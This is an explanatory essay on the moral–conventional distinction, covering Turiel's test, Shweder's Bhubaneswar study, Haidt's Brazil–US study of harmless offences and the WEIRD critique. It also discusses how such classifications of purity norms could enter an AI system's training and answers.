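# Purity norms, the moral–conventional distinction and the charge of WEIRD bias in AI

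## What is the difference between a moral rule and a convention?

In psychology and philosophy, the moral–conventional distinction separates rules that people think hold everywhere, whatever an authority says, from rules that they think depend on authority or local custom. Most people who think it wrong to hit a child also think it would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, or if the child lived in another country. Few think the same about wearing pajamas to school. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used this contrast to identify which of a person's judgments are moral. The contested cases are purity norms, which are rules about sex, food, the body or sacred things that people believe guard against defilement or desecration. Many people who follow these rules regard them as moral. An influential school of psychologists reserves the word "moral" for rules about harm, justice and rights,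 and its critics regard that limit as a Western habit.

The label can change the answer that an AI assistant gives. Suppose a man from a devout Hindu family writes that his widowed aunt has started eating fish, which widows in her community do not do, and asks whether she is doing something wrong. If the assistant treats the rule as a custom, it will reply that practice varies and that the choice is hers. If it treats the rule as a religious requirement, it will explain what the tradition demands and of whom. If it treats the rule as a moral one, "it depends where you live" is no answer at all, any more than it would be about kicking a dog. The facts about the aunt are the same each time. (The case is adapted from a 1987 study by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues, whose Hindu participants in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar judged a widow's fish-eating a serious wrong.)

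### Turiel's test

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the moral/conventional task, the test on which most of this literature relies. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg had argued that children between about two and a half and six think wrong means whatever gets punished, and that they separate morality from custom only later. Turiel doubted this. To show that small children already distinguish the two, he designed the task to identify which kind of judgment a child was making from the child's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains how it works. The two vignettes below and the question about the teacher come from a recent version that Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, gave to American four-year-olds.

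1. The researcher describes an act in a sentence. "This child hit this child" is one vignette and "This child wore pajamas to school" is another. The participant says whether the act is wrong, or how bad it is.
2. The researcher asks about authority: would the act be all right if the child's teacher allowed it? A participant who treats the rule as moral says that hitting would still be wrong. Pajamas, on the other hand, become fine once the teacher approves.
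3. The researcher moves the act somewhere else. Would it be wrong at a school in another town or another country, or at some other time? Hitting would be. Pajamas would depend on what that school allows.
4. The researcher asks why the act is wrong. For hitting, participants usually mention that it hurts. For pajamas they mention the rules, what people expect, or getting into trouble.

The middle two steps test for authority independence and generality. Authority independence is the judgment that an act would be wrong even if the relevant authority allowed it. Generality is the judgment that it would be wrong in other places and at other times. Turiel scores a judgment as moral when it has both features and as conventional when it has neither. A convention, in this sense, is a rule that people think is binding because of local agreement or authority, and so could rightly be different elsewhere.

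From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, researchers ran the task many times with familiar acts like these, and the answers overwhelmingly matched Turiel's predictions. By age four, most children responded systematically differently to the two kinds of act. These findings were strong evidence against Kohlberg's account of young children. They also launched social domain theory, the research programme of Turiel, Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and Melanie Killen, who hold that people everywhere separate morality from convention.

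However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2002 conference paper in which Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker found that children did not distinguish moral from conventional acts when they considered the acts equally serious. This suggests that some of the usual contrast may come from comparing serious acts with trivial ones.

A deeper worry is that the two questions may not pick out moral judgments at all. Turiel took them from philosophy. R. M. Hare had proposed that moral rules must be universalizable, and Alan Gewirth that nobody can escape a moral obligation by pointing to an institution's practices. Other philosophers rejected such conditions, and decades of argument about the definition of morality produced nothing close to a consensus. Turiel built his test on some of the disputed features without resolving that argument.

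One defence is that the features do in fact occur together, as the properties of gold do, so psychologists have discovered a real kind of judgment. The philosopher Stephen Stich denies this. His *Did religion play a role in the evolution of morality?* (2019) cites a study he ran with Daniel Fessler and others in seven societies, five of them small-scale, using vignettes about theft, wife-beating, rape and other adult wrongs. In all seven, participants judged the acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. In four, an authority's approval also made the acts seem less bad. Stich concludes that Turiel's cluster "shatters". That goes further than the result he reports, since someone can think a distant rape less bad than a nearby one and still think it wrong. Other researchers have also disputed the study's methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as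 open. The task is still the best-known instrument available, but a "moral" score on it is evidence rather than proof of how a person regards a rule.

### The harm-and-rights criterion is a separate claim

Neither the authority question nor the other-place question is about harm, so a rule about hats could count as moral under both if someone sincerely thought bare heads were wrong in every country, regardless of what the authorities said.

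The harm-and-rights criterion is the view that a rule is moral only if it concerns harm, justice or rights. The moral domain is the set of rules that a person or group treats as moral rather than as etiquette, law, prudence or taste. Turiel wrote in 1983 that this domain consists of "prescriptive judgments of justice, rights and welfare". He and his colleagues listed only justice in 1977, then added rights and welfare, and more recently fairness and equality.

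This is best read as a hypothesis about which acts will pass the test. Half of it is well supported, since participants in social domain studies almost always give the moral pattern of answers when an act plainly hurts someone. Researchers dispute the other half, the prediction that people will not give that pattern for an act that involves no harm, injustice or violated right. Purity norms matter so much in this literature because they seem to be the most likely counterexamples.

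The test and the hypothesis are easy to confuse because the fourth step of the task collects people's reasons. If a researcher scores a judgment as moral only when the person mentions harm, no judgment about a harmless act can count as moral, and the hypothesis becomes true by definition. Stich avoids this by listing appeal to harm, justice or rights as one property, and authority independence, generality across places and generality across times as three others. He then asks whether the four in fact occur together.

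In 1991, Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb reported what American high school and college students thought about incest. A substantial number judged it wrong, including in other countries and whatever the law allowed, so their judgments pass both tests for a moral rule. Asked why it was wrong, they typically appealed to psychological normality, biological or religious order, or custom rather than harm. The researchers nevertheless decided not to call these judgments moral, because they thought it more precise to keep the word for prototypical cases. That is a legitimate choice of definition, but it isn't evidence that people confine morality to harm.

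The criterion also does not clearly fit every item on its own list. In a study by Yucel and colleagues, four-year-olds judged taking more than one's share to be about as bad as breaking a convention and much less bad than hitting, even when the researchers made clear that both children had done the same amount of work.

### Four kinds of rule, not two

Authority independence and generality are different properties, so a rule can have one without the other. There are four possible combinations, and only two have names in Turiel's scoring.

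| | Wrong in other places and times too | Wrong only here, or only for us |
|---|---|---|
| Still wrong if the authority allows it | Moral: hitting a child | Mixed: a religious rule that no clergy can repeal but that does not bind outsiders |
| All right if the authority allows it | Mixed: an act that God has forbidden to everyone and could permit | Conventional: wearing pajamas to school |

Some people hold norms that belong in the upper-right cell. Nucci and Turiel (1993), in *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality*, interviewed 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16, and later 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children, about moral rules and other rules of their religion. The children thought that religious authorities could not change the moral rules or some of the others, but that only the moral rules applied to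 people outside the faith. A religious rule that no human being can cancel, but that binds only members, is neither moral nor conventional on Turiel's scoring. Secular norms can follow the same pattern. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found in 2002 that American college students treated a breach of etiquette as wrong whatever the authority said, though not as wrong everywhere.

The lower-left entry is hypothetical. Someone could believe that God banned an act for all humanity and that the act would be all right if God lifted the ban.

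That example raises a problem that did not arise in the schoolroom version of the task, where the teacher was the only authority. In a religious setting, the interviewer has to choose which authority to ask about. Nucci and Turiel's participants thought that the nonmoral religious rules, unlike the moral ones, depended on God having made them. A dietary rule of this kind therefore belongs in the upper-right cell if the interviewer asks about clergy, but in the lower-right cell, with the pajamas example, if the interviewer asks about God. Few believers would think the second placement describes their rule. The choice of authority may matter less for moral rules. Reinecke and Solomon, in *Children deny that God could change morality*, asked 129 children in the United States whether God could change various moral propositions, and found an emerging tendency to answer that even God's power over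 them has limits.

The man asking about his aunt, then, may think that the rule binds her absolutely but does not bind a Christian widow at all. The question "moral or conventional?" leaves out that possibility.

### What "moral" is opposed to

The word "moral" has two opposites, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion. Frankena pointed out in *Ethics* (1973) that "moral" sometimes means right or good, as opposed to "immoral". At other times it means belonging to morality rather than to art, science, law, convention or religion, and its opposite is "nonmoral". A racist's conviction that two people of different colours must not marry may well be a moral judgment in this second sense, even though it is false.

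The moral/conventional task tests only whether people treat a judgment as moral rather than nonmoral. If the aunt's neighbours say that her eating fish would be wrong in any country, even if the priest permitted it, a psychologist learns that they treat the rule as moral, but no survey of them can settle whether the aunt has done anything wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, social domain theorists and some of their critics show that a judgment is moral as opposed to conventional, then write as if they had shown it to be true. An AI assistant can also confuse these two questions, either by taking a community's moral conviction as settling what is wrong or by declining to call the conviction moral because it thinks the conviction is mistaken.

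Frankena also defined convention differently from Turiel. He thought that convention rests largely on appearance, taste and convenience, while morality deals with matters of greater social importance. He added that a legislature or an official can deliberately create or change law, but not morality or convention. On Turiel's account, a person in charge can change a convention, so a school dress code that the principal may rewrite is a standard example. On Frankena's description, the same dress code looks more like law. Anyone who calls a purity norm "just convention" should therefore be ready to say which sense they mean.

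### Purity norms and the WEIRD charge

Purity norms are common across traditions that otherwise share little. The Developing Belief Network, a consortium that studies children's religious thinking in 39 cultural-religious groups across 17 countries, has included several in its interviews (Weisman, Ghossainy and colleagues, 2024, *The development and diversity of religious cognition and behavior*). In its materials for Lebanon, printed in *Working across religions, cultures, settings, and development*, a Druze woman eats pork and a Muslim woman prays without first performing the ritual washing. The researchers also prepared versions in which the person is not a member of the religion, which are needed to detect a norm that binds only members. Other purity norms include the Hindu widow's abstention from fish and the rule against defecating in a Buddhist temple. A secular example is the feeling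 that nobody should clean a toilet with the national flag.

Whether a rule is a purity norm depends partly on people's reasons for it, so the same rule can be a purity norm for one person but not for another. A man may avoid pork because he finds it defiling, or only because his family never bought it. The definition also leaves open where in the table a purity norm falls. The students condemned incest in every country, for example, whereas the Orthodox child expects only Jews to keep a Jewish rule, so the two norms differ in generality. Any claim that purity norms as a class are moral or conventional therefore needs evidence about particular rules and people.

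Charges of parochialism often use the acronym WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced it in *The Weirdest People in the World?* to describe the populations that most psychologists had studied. They cited a survey of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of the people studied came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. They expected the psychological similarities among human beings to be large, but objected that researchers could not tell the shared parts from the local ones while they kept sampling the same populations, which were outliers in many of the available comparisons.

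Applied to morality, the charge is that psychologists observed educated Westerners moralizing harm and treating the rest as a matter of taste, and mistook this habit for a feature of the species. Narrow samples make that mistake possible but don't show that it happened. Social domain theorists can fairly reply that they and others have found the same pattern in participants of many nationalities and religions. But that evidence is limited, because most of those studies used acts that children can discuss comfortably, such as hitting someone or wearing pajamas to school. If Hindu and American children agree about hitting, they may still disagree about whether a widow may eat fish.

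### Where a classification can enter an AI system

The claim that an AI system treats purity norms as conventions could refer to the developer's written rules, the human judgments used in training, or the system's answers.

Developers write documents that describe how a model should behave, and they use them in training or include them in the model's instructions. Such a document can distinguish moral rules from conventions without using the word "convention". Under an instruction to respect cultural differences over food and dress but hold firm against cruelty, the aunt's fish counts as a matter of convention and the kicked dog as a moral matter. If a company publishes its document, anyone can check whether it makes this distinction.

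Human judgments are harder to inspect. In one common method, people compare two draft answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. If most of them prefer "that is her own decision" to an answer that takes the rule seriously as a moral claim, the model will come to favour the first kind of answer even if nobody wrote a policy requiring it. The result depends heavily on who these people are and what the developer told them to look for, so Henrich's sampling problem applies here almost unchanged.

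Researchers need to test the model's answers separately, because a model also learns from a huge body of text and may pick up a way of sorting rules that neither its developer nor its raters intended. A researcher can put Turiel's questions to the model directly by asking whether it would be wrong for the widow to eat fish if her priest allowed it, and whether it would be wrong for a widow in another country. The researcher should also send the nephew's message, because a model might accurately report, when asked, that many Hindus regard the rule as moral and still tell the nephew that it is only a matter of custom.

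## Why did Shweder call the harm-and-rights criterion parochial?

A good test of the harm-and-rights criterion needs rules that people care about deeply but that seem, at least to outsiders, to protect nobody. Richard Shweder found many such rules in Bhubaneswar. With Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, he compared how people judged them there and near his university in Chicago. The results became the best-known evidence that the criterion describes one society's morality rather than everyone's.

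### The Bhubaneswar study

For *Culture and moral development* (1987), Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen. The Indian participants lived in an old temple town within Bhubaneswar, in Orissa (now Odisha). Some came from families of Brahmans, the priestly caste, and others from families that higher castes regarded as "untouchable". The American participants came from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, a middle-class area near the University of Chicago. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Jonathan Haidt counts 600 interviews: 180 children and 60 adults in Hyde Park, a matching group of Brahmans, and 120 people from the "untouchable" castes.

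Neither group was typical of its country. Turiel points out in *The Culture of Morality* (2002) that the Brahmans were orthodox Hindus whose status depended on their part in the temple's rituals. Hyde Park was a secular university neighbourhood. The groups differed in religious practice and probably in schooling, as well as in nationality, and any of these could explain a difference in their answers.

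The researchers read participants short descriptions of behaviour, 39 by Haidt's count, on topics including food, dress, forms of address, sleeping arrangements, incest, begging, nepotism, wife-beating and funeral rites. Participants said whether each behaviour was wrong and how serious it was. The researchers then asked questions similar to Turiel's about whether people could change the rule and whether it held elsewhere. They also asked whether the person should "be stopped from doing that or punished in some way".

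The table gives some of the results, which come from accounts of the study by Turiel and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Behaviour | Hyde Park | Bhubaneswar |
|---|---|---|
| A man kicks a dog that is asleep on the road | Morally wrong | Morally wrong |
| A father breaks a promise to his son | Wrong | Wrong |
| The day after his father's death, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken | Not wrong | A serious moral wrong |
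| A widow eats fish two or three times a week | Not wrong | A serious moral wrong |
| A husband beats his wife "black and blue" because she went to a film without his permission | Wrong | Acceptable |
| A son claims most of his dead father's property and lets his sister have little of it | Wrong | Acceptable |

Both groups agreed about the dog, as Turiel would have predicted, and about hospital workers who refuse to treat an accident victim and a child who destroys another child's property. The son and the widow are a problem for Turiel because neither obviously hurts anyone, yet the Indian participants judged both acts to be serious wrongs and gave answers that the researchers classified as moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Indian participants treated a "vanishingly small" number of breaches across the whole study as merely conventional.

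That last finding is less secure than the verdicts on the son and the widow. Social domain theorists do not accept the question about punishment as a test of moral judgment, because people also punish breaches of convention, such as when a pupil gets detention for breaking the dress code. If some judgments counted as moral partly because participants wanted the offender punished, the study would have found too few conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also doubts that Shweder's questions were a fair test of Turiel's hypothesis.

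The Hyde Park participants saw nothing wrong with what the widow did. This differs from judging that she broke a convention, because a breach of convention is still wrong where the rule is in force. The study therefore found acts that Indians condemned on moral grounds and Americans permitted, rather than an act that Indians placed under morality and Americans under convention.

### Shweder's explanation

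Shweder concluded that people in Bhubaneswar had a much larger moral domain than Turiel's definition allowed, and almost no separate category of convention. He argued that people can regard a rule as a convention only if they believe that human beings made the social order and could have made it differently, as many Westerners do. In Shweder's account, quoted by Turiel, Western morality separates the social order from the natural order and founds obligations on "free contracts, promises, or consent among autonomous individuals", so any rule that doesn't protect an individual looks optional in such a society.

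Someone who thinks that the social order is part of nature has no reason to separate morality from convention. To that person, the rules for how a son mourns and what a widow eats are not local arrangements that people could change. The harm-and-rights criterion is parochial in the sense that it follows naturally from one view of society, and psychologists who held that view took the criterion for a fact about moral thinking in general.

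The dispute is also about how children learn. Turiel thinks that a child can work out that hitting is wrong by seeing that it hurts. This would explain why children everywhere condemn hitting, but it doesn't obviously explain how a child would learn a rule about fish. Shweder and colleagues proposed a "social communication" theory, in which children learn moral ideas from what the adults around them say and do. In one of their examples, Oriya-speaking children in Orissa learn to keep away from menstruating women and from people of lower caste. No adult needs to explain the rule, because a child who is repeatedly told not to touch someone learns that touching is dangerous, and that purity, cleanliness and rank go together. The child could come to see a touch as wrong without ever seeing it hurt anyone.

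### The reply: different beliefs about the facts

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in 1987 that the Indian and American participants could have the same idea of morality and still reach different verdicts, because they had different informational assumptions. These are factual or metaphysical beliefs that can make an act seem harmful or harmless.

Western disagreements can have the same structure. Turiel mentions a ballot proposal to declare Oakland, California, a "no-spanking zone". Voters rejected it, and he supposes most of them believed spanking could be an effective and necessary way to discipline children. If so, they may have cared about children's welfare just as much as the proposal's supporters did.

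The reply explains the verdict on the widow by adding beliefs that the Indian participants held and the Americans lacked:

1. Fish is a "hot" food, which stimulates a widow's sexual appetite.
2. Her desire may lead her to have sex.
3. This would offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering.
4. It is wrong to cause such suffering.

An American participant can accept the fourth statement while believing none of the others, and will then see only a woman having dinner. According to Turiel and his colleagues, the two participants disagree about food and spirits, but both think it wrong to make others suffer. The case of the son works the same way. The Indian participants believed that if he eats chicken the day after his father's death, his father's soul will not receive salvation. Shweder himself had reported this belief in a 1985 paper with Miller.

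The psychologist Solomon Asch used this style of argument in 1952, before the dispute began, to discuss societies in which people put their elderly parents to death. If they believe that the dead forever keep the health they had when they died, a son who kills his father while the old man is still vigorous may be acting from the same concern that leads other sons to pay for a nursing home.

Asch's example shows that a difference in beliefs can look like a difference in morality. It doesn't show that this is what happened in Bhubaneswar, and Turiel words his conclusion carefully: the comparison "has not established" that Indians and Americans differ in their moral or conventional judgments. To go further, he would need evidence that participants condemned the widow because of what they believed about her husband's spirit. People can hold a belief about the consequences of breaking a rule without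 that belief being their reason for the rule. A researcher could check by changing the facts. Would it still be wrong for a widow to eat fish if fish had no effect on desire, or if she were ninety? If participants said yes, the belief about hot food would not explain their verdict. (Haidt later tried another approach, which was to look for acts that participants themselves considered harmless.)

The reply also fits some rows of the table better than others. Everyone knows that a beaten wife is hurt. Shweder explains the Indian verdict by saying that Oriya Brahmans compare the husband's action to the corporal punishment of a soldier who leaves his base without permission. That comparison is mostly a view about what husbands are entitled to do, and it is hard to see which factual discovery would refute it. The rule about wife-beating is not a purity norm, so the case doesn't help Shweder's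 argument about harmless acts. But the case makes it unlikely that the two groups differed only in their factual beliefs.

### Does harm to a soul count as harm?

The reply depends on counting harm to a soul as harm, which Turiel does. He connects the rules about widows and sons to preventing harm to "nonearthly and nonobserved entities", though he admits that people on earth cannot easily verify such harm.

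This seems right as far as it goes. The moral/conventional task measures how participants see an act, and someone who thinks a father has lost his salvation thinks something terrible has happened to him. A researcher's disbelief in souls would be a strange reason to ignore that. Turiel and his colleagues took a similar approach in their 1991 study of Americans' views on contested issues. Many participants who objected to abortion said it harmed the unborn child, and the researchers could record that reason without settling what a fetus is.

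However, the criterion then means something different from what many readers assume. A rule is moral for a person only if that person believes that breaking it would harm someone, treat someone unjustly or violate someone's rights, and the victim may be a ghost. By this standard, the rule about fish is moral for the participants in Bhubaneswar, so Turiel's reply does not support classifying it as a convention. If Turiel is right, he saves the criterion by agreeing with Shweder about how these participants regard the widow.

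The wider definition of harm also makes the criterion harder to test. Communities that take purity norms seriously often believe that breaking them harms the offender's soul, an ancestor or the harvest. If researchers can cite such beliefs whenever participants condemn an apparently harmless act, almost no result from a devout community could count against the criterion. Researchers can avoid this only by finding out what each participant thinks the act does, and to whom, separately from whether the participant condemns it.

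The husband's spirit suffers because he is offended, presumably because he thinks a widow should remain faithful to her husband. His suffering then depends on the norm that it is supposed to explain. Social domain theorists already have a way to deal with such harm among the living. A dinner guest with revolting table manners upsets the other guests, yet they still treat the rule he breaks as a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 explanation by Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, which is that such harms exist only because of norms that people could regard as arbitrary and agree to change, whereas a blow hurts under any set of norms. It isn't clear why a spirit's offense should make a widow's diet a moral matter if the guests' offense doesn't make table manners one.

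A defender of Turiel could answer that the participants do not think anyone could change the norm about widows. That may be true, but then they regard the rule as moral because they think it cannot be changed, not because breaking it causes harm. The father's soul is a better case for Turiel, because losing salvation is a loss to the father whatever he believes about eating chicken.

The claim that people in very different societies regard harming others as a moral matter still stands. The study supports it, since Brahmans and Chicagoans agreed about the dog, the broken promise and the accident victim. The stronger claim, that people regard only harming others as a moral matter, needs evidence that neither side produced in 1987.

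### Madden and other later research

Social domain theorists also dispute Shweder's finding that Indians have almost no conventions. They cite, among other studies, a 1992 dissertation by Madden on social reasoning in India. Turiel lists it among research showing that Indians and Americans judge harm and fairness similarly, and adds that other studies have found Indians making conventional judgments too. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, cites Madden alongside research from Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, and concludes that children in traditional societies make both moral and conventional judgments and also recognise areas of personal choice.

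Both authors mention Madden's dissertation without describing its participants or results, so it provides little evidence here. Shweder had himself found agreement about harm, so that was never in dispute. The evidence about convention matters more. If Indian children regard some rules as conventions, Shweder was wrong to conclude that the category hardly exists for them. But he could still be right about purity norms. A girl in Bhubaneswar might think that her principal can change the school uniform but that nobody can make it right for her widowed grandmother to eat fish.

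Later research counts more strongly against another part of Shweder's original position, his 1987 contrast between a Western morality based on rights and an Indian morality based on duties. Wainryb cites studies in which children and adolescents in China, and among the Druze in northern Israel, regarded freedom of speech and religion as rights that did not depend on existing laws. She also cites a 2002 review of many earlier studies, which found that differences between "individualistic" and "collectivistic" societies were neither large nor systematic. Concern for rights is therefore not peculiar to the West. The charge of parochialism, however, requires only that many people also regard things other than harm and rights as moral matters.

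### The three ethics

Shweder moved in this direction himself. In 1997, he and three colleagues proposed that people throughout the world draw on three kinds of ethics. Turiel sees this as a somewhat tempered version of the earlier position, and suggests that Shweder may have recognised that Indians also make judgments about harm, justice and rights. It is the nearest thing to a rejoinder in this exchange. Behaviour from the Bhubaneswar interviews can illustrate each of the three:

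- The ethics of autonomy concerns individuals and their welfare, rights and fair treatment. A father who breaks a promise to his son wrongs the boy as an individual.
- The ethics of community concerns the duties that come with a person's place in a family or other group. Participants in Bhubaneswar thought it wrong for a woman to eat with her husband's elder brother, because those two relatives should not be on intimate terms.
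- The ethics of divinity concerns the sacred order, and people's duty to keep themselves pure and avoid degradation. Participants thought that a menstruating woman should avoid contact with others because she was polluted.

Shweder and his colleagues still thought that societies differed in emphasis, with autonomy dominant in the United States but subordinate to community and divinity in India. They no longer had to claim that Indians lacked a concern that Americans had, or the reverse. In their view, the harm-and-rights criterion describes the ethic of autonomy accurately but leaves out the ethics of community and divinity.

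Most purity norms seem to belong under divinity, but people can hold the same rule for several reasons. A neighbour might object to the widow eating fish because it will hurt her husband's spirit (autonomy), because a widow owes his family a certain way of life (community), or because the food defiles her (divinity). The neighbour might also hold all three reasons. Shweder can therefore answer Turiel that even if some participants believed the husband's spirit would suffer, they may have had other reasons that were sufficient on their own.

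The scheme doesn't establish that purity can make a rule moral by itself, because it sorts the reasons people give, and someone can mention purity while mainly worrying about harm. To show that purity is enough, researchers would have to find people who see no harm in an act, object to it only as defiling, and still say it would be wrong elsewhere and even if an authority allowed it. Some psychologists doubt that such people exist, because they think every moral judgment involves perceived harm.

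A dominant ethic also does not mean that everyone in a society behaves alike. An essay in *Items & Issues* (2000) describes a later study, by Shweder and others, of where members of 160 families in Bhubaneswar slept on a single night. The arrangements followed no fixed pattern. In one family, the father slept beside his six-year-old daughter while the mother slept beside two younger children. According to the essay, researchers must rule out a lack of space before they explain sleeping arrangements by culture. In his reply, Turiel asks for the same caution about moral judgments, where the factor to rule out is a difference in beliefs about souls.

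### Parochial does not mean relative

Shweder argued that psychologists had set the boundary of the moral domain too narrowly. His claim is about what people treat as moral, and it does not imply that all moral codes are equally right. A reader can accept that Oriya Brahmans thought a husband was morally justified in beating a disobedient wife and still think they were badly wrong.

Someone who is certain that real moral wrongs always involve harm, injustice or violated rights can also accept Shweder's findings, and will say that the participants in Bhubaneswar had a mistaken moral belief about fish. If the findings are sound, they rule out the suggestion that the participants had no moral belief about fish and were only reporting a custom.

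People often confuse these questions because research like Shweder's has been used to argue for tolerance. Wainryb observes that when cultural psychologists say each culture's point of view makes sense from the inside, others usually take this to mean that outsiders should respect or at least tolerate it. The inference needs another moral premise, because a practice can make sense to the people who follow it and still be cruel. Wainryb also objects that the argument assumes each culture has only one point of view, when a widow may not see the rule about fish as the Brahmans do.

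## Do people call acts morally wrong when they see no harm in them?

Turiel could explain the verdict on the widow by pointing to a harm that people in Bhubaneswar believed in. To rule out that explanation, researchers needed acts that the participants themselves considered harmless. Jonathan Haidt started looking for such acts in 1989, as a graduate student. With Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, psychologists at two Brazilian universities, he wrote stories about people who do something disgusting or disrespectful in private, and interviewed 360 people in the United States and Brazil about them. Their 1993 paper, *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, reports that in both countries many participants said nobody was hurt and still condemned the act.

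### The dog, the flag and the chicken

The researchers wrote five stories about acts that would offend people in both countries but had no obvious victim:

- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then gets too busy and doesn't go.
- A car kills a family's dog outside their house. They have heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the dog and eat it for dinner.
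- A brother and sister find a hiding place and kiss each other passionately on the mouth.
- A man buys a dead chicken once a week, has sexual intercourse with it, then cooks it and eats it. (Only the adults heard this one.)

The acts, such as the woman cleaning her bathroom, take place in private so that there are no onlookers to upset. Turiel had pointed out that burning a flag in public or wearing a bikini to a funeral upsets other people, so someone who cares only about harm can still condemn it.

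For comparison, the researchers added three stories of the kind that social domain theorists use. A girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, a boy wears ordinary clothes to a school that requires a uniform, and a man eats all his food with his hands.

They interviewed people in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and in Recife in its poor northeast. In each city they recruited 30 adults and 30 children of high social status, and the same numbers of low status. The high-status adults were all university students. In Philadelphia, they recruited the students on a walkway at the University of Pennsylvania and the low-status adults outside a McDonald's in the poor neighbourhood around the campus. The low-status adults in Porto Alegre were maids, gardeners and other labourers who worked in students' homes. Those in Recife attended a night school for people with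 at most an eighth-grade education. The children, aged 10 to 12, came from private and public schools.

After each story, the interviewer asked how wrong the act was and why, whether anyone was hurt, whether it would bother the participant to see it, and whether the person who did it should be "stopped or punished in any way". The last question described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one of them was bad or wrong. This question covers generality, one half of Turiel's test.

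The table gives average percentages for the harmless stories. The third column of figures leaves out cases where the participant saw some harm or would not have been bothered.

| Group | Adults: stop or punish | Adults: wrong in other countries | The same, harmless and bothersome cases only | Children: wrong in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 63 | 70 | 76 | 93 |
| Recife, high status | 35 | 26 | 33 | 82 |
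| Porto Alegre, low status | 57 | 64 | 79 | 86 |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 34 | 29 | 28 | 58 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 63 | 63 | 60 | 72 |
| Philadelphia, high status | 19 | 14 | 10 | 25 |

(The Philadelphia school board refused to let the researchers read the kissing story to public school children. Those children heard instead about a boy who makes himself vomit so that he can eat more candy.)

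### Status mattered more than country, at least for adults

Among adults, only the students come close to the pattern in the last row of the table, which every row should roughly match if people everywhere confined morality to harm. Averaged over the three cities, low-status adults judged the act wrong in other countries 66% of the time, and students 23% of the time. The Brazilian adults differed from the Philadelphians by only about nine percentage points. Haidt describes the variation by social class as "much greater" than the variation between Brazil and the United States.

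The children fit that description less well. On the same question, the gap between high-status and low-status children was about 29 points, but the gap between Brazilian and American children was about 31. Private school children in Recife were far more likely than public school children in Philadelphia to say the acts should be stopped or punished (85% against 69%), and somewhat more likely to condemn them on the question about other countries. Country therefore mattered at least as much as status among eleven-year-olds. The researchers recruited the children in much the same way in all three cities, which they could not do with the adults, so ignoring this result would be a mistake.

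The high- and low-status groups also differed in other ways. In Philadelphia, all the high-status participants were White, while all the low-status participants were Black and most were Baptists. In Porto Alegre, everyone in the sample was White and almost everyone was Catholic, but the gap between labourers and students was still 64% against 29%, so neither race nor denomination can explain it. Schooling might, since the labourers had spent fewer than eight years in school on average.

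These findings change how the WEIRD charge should be read, because being educated and comparatively rich seems to have mattered more than being Western for the adults in Haidt and colleagues' study. A psychologist who compared only students in Philadelphia and Recife would have found two fairly permissive groups and might have concluded that Americans and Brazilians agree. Haidt and colleagues themselves warn that studies of college students exaggerate how alike people's moral views are.

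### Did participants think the acts were harmless?

People often called the acts morally wrong without seeing harm in them, but not always. Adults mentioned harm in 38% of cases. They did so most often for the kissing story (59%), citing harms such as guilt, damage to the siblings' sexual development, or distress to the parents if they found out. A third saw harm in eating the dog, mostly because the family might get ill. A few participants said that the flag was hurt.

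Most of these harms fell on the person who did the act. Adults named another victim in only 13% of cases. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much harm they saw, which makes it hard to extend Turiel's reply about Bhubaneswar to this study. The labourers and the students disagreed about whether the acts were wrong, but not because the labourers believed in more victims. When the researchers dropped the cases in which a participant mentioned harm, the difference between the status groups remained.

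However, Chapman (2018) notes that people may see harmful consequences in a story even when its writer has removed any explicit harm. Someone might vaguely sense that eating the dog will damage the family, yet answer "no" when an interviewer asks whether anyone is hurt, and the filter would not catch this person.

People can also make the opposite mistake and mention a harm that has little to do with their verdict. One child condemned the woman with the flag, then hesitantly suggested that the rags might clog the drain. If the drain had been his reason, he would presumably have objected to other rags too. Haidt and colleagues think that people sometimes condemn an act first and look for a victim afterwards.

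They tested this indirectly by checking which question better matched a participant's answer about other countries. In the seven groups that mostly moralized the stories, the question "would it bother you?" matched in 70% of cases and the question about harm in 56%. In the four permissive groups, which were the three sets of students and the private school children in Philadelphia, the harm question matched in 66% of cases and the bother question in 55%. This fits the idea that some people condemn acts that offend them even when they see no victim. But it is only a correlation, and people may be bothered by an act because they already think it wrong.

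### Did the interviews detect moral judgments?

Haidt and colleagues asked about punishment, not about what would happen if an authority allowed the act. Their results show why social domain theorists distrust the punishment question. 62% of the students in Philadelphia said that the boy without a uniform should be stopped or punished, but only 7% thought that going without one was wrong in other countries. The first column of the table is therefore weak evidence of moral judgment, and the case depends on the question about other countries.

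Some participants may also have called everything wrong. In pilot interviews, many children said that even eating with one's hands was wrong everywhere, and the researchers suspected that the children were trying to look good. So before the real interview, the researchers explained to each child that some foreign customs, such as unfamiliar foods, are fine, while others, such as slavery, are bad. They also replaced any child who would not agree that a girl in blue clothes was doing nothing wrong.

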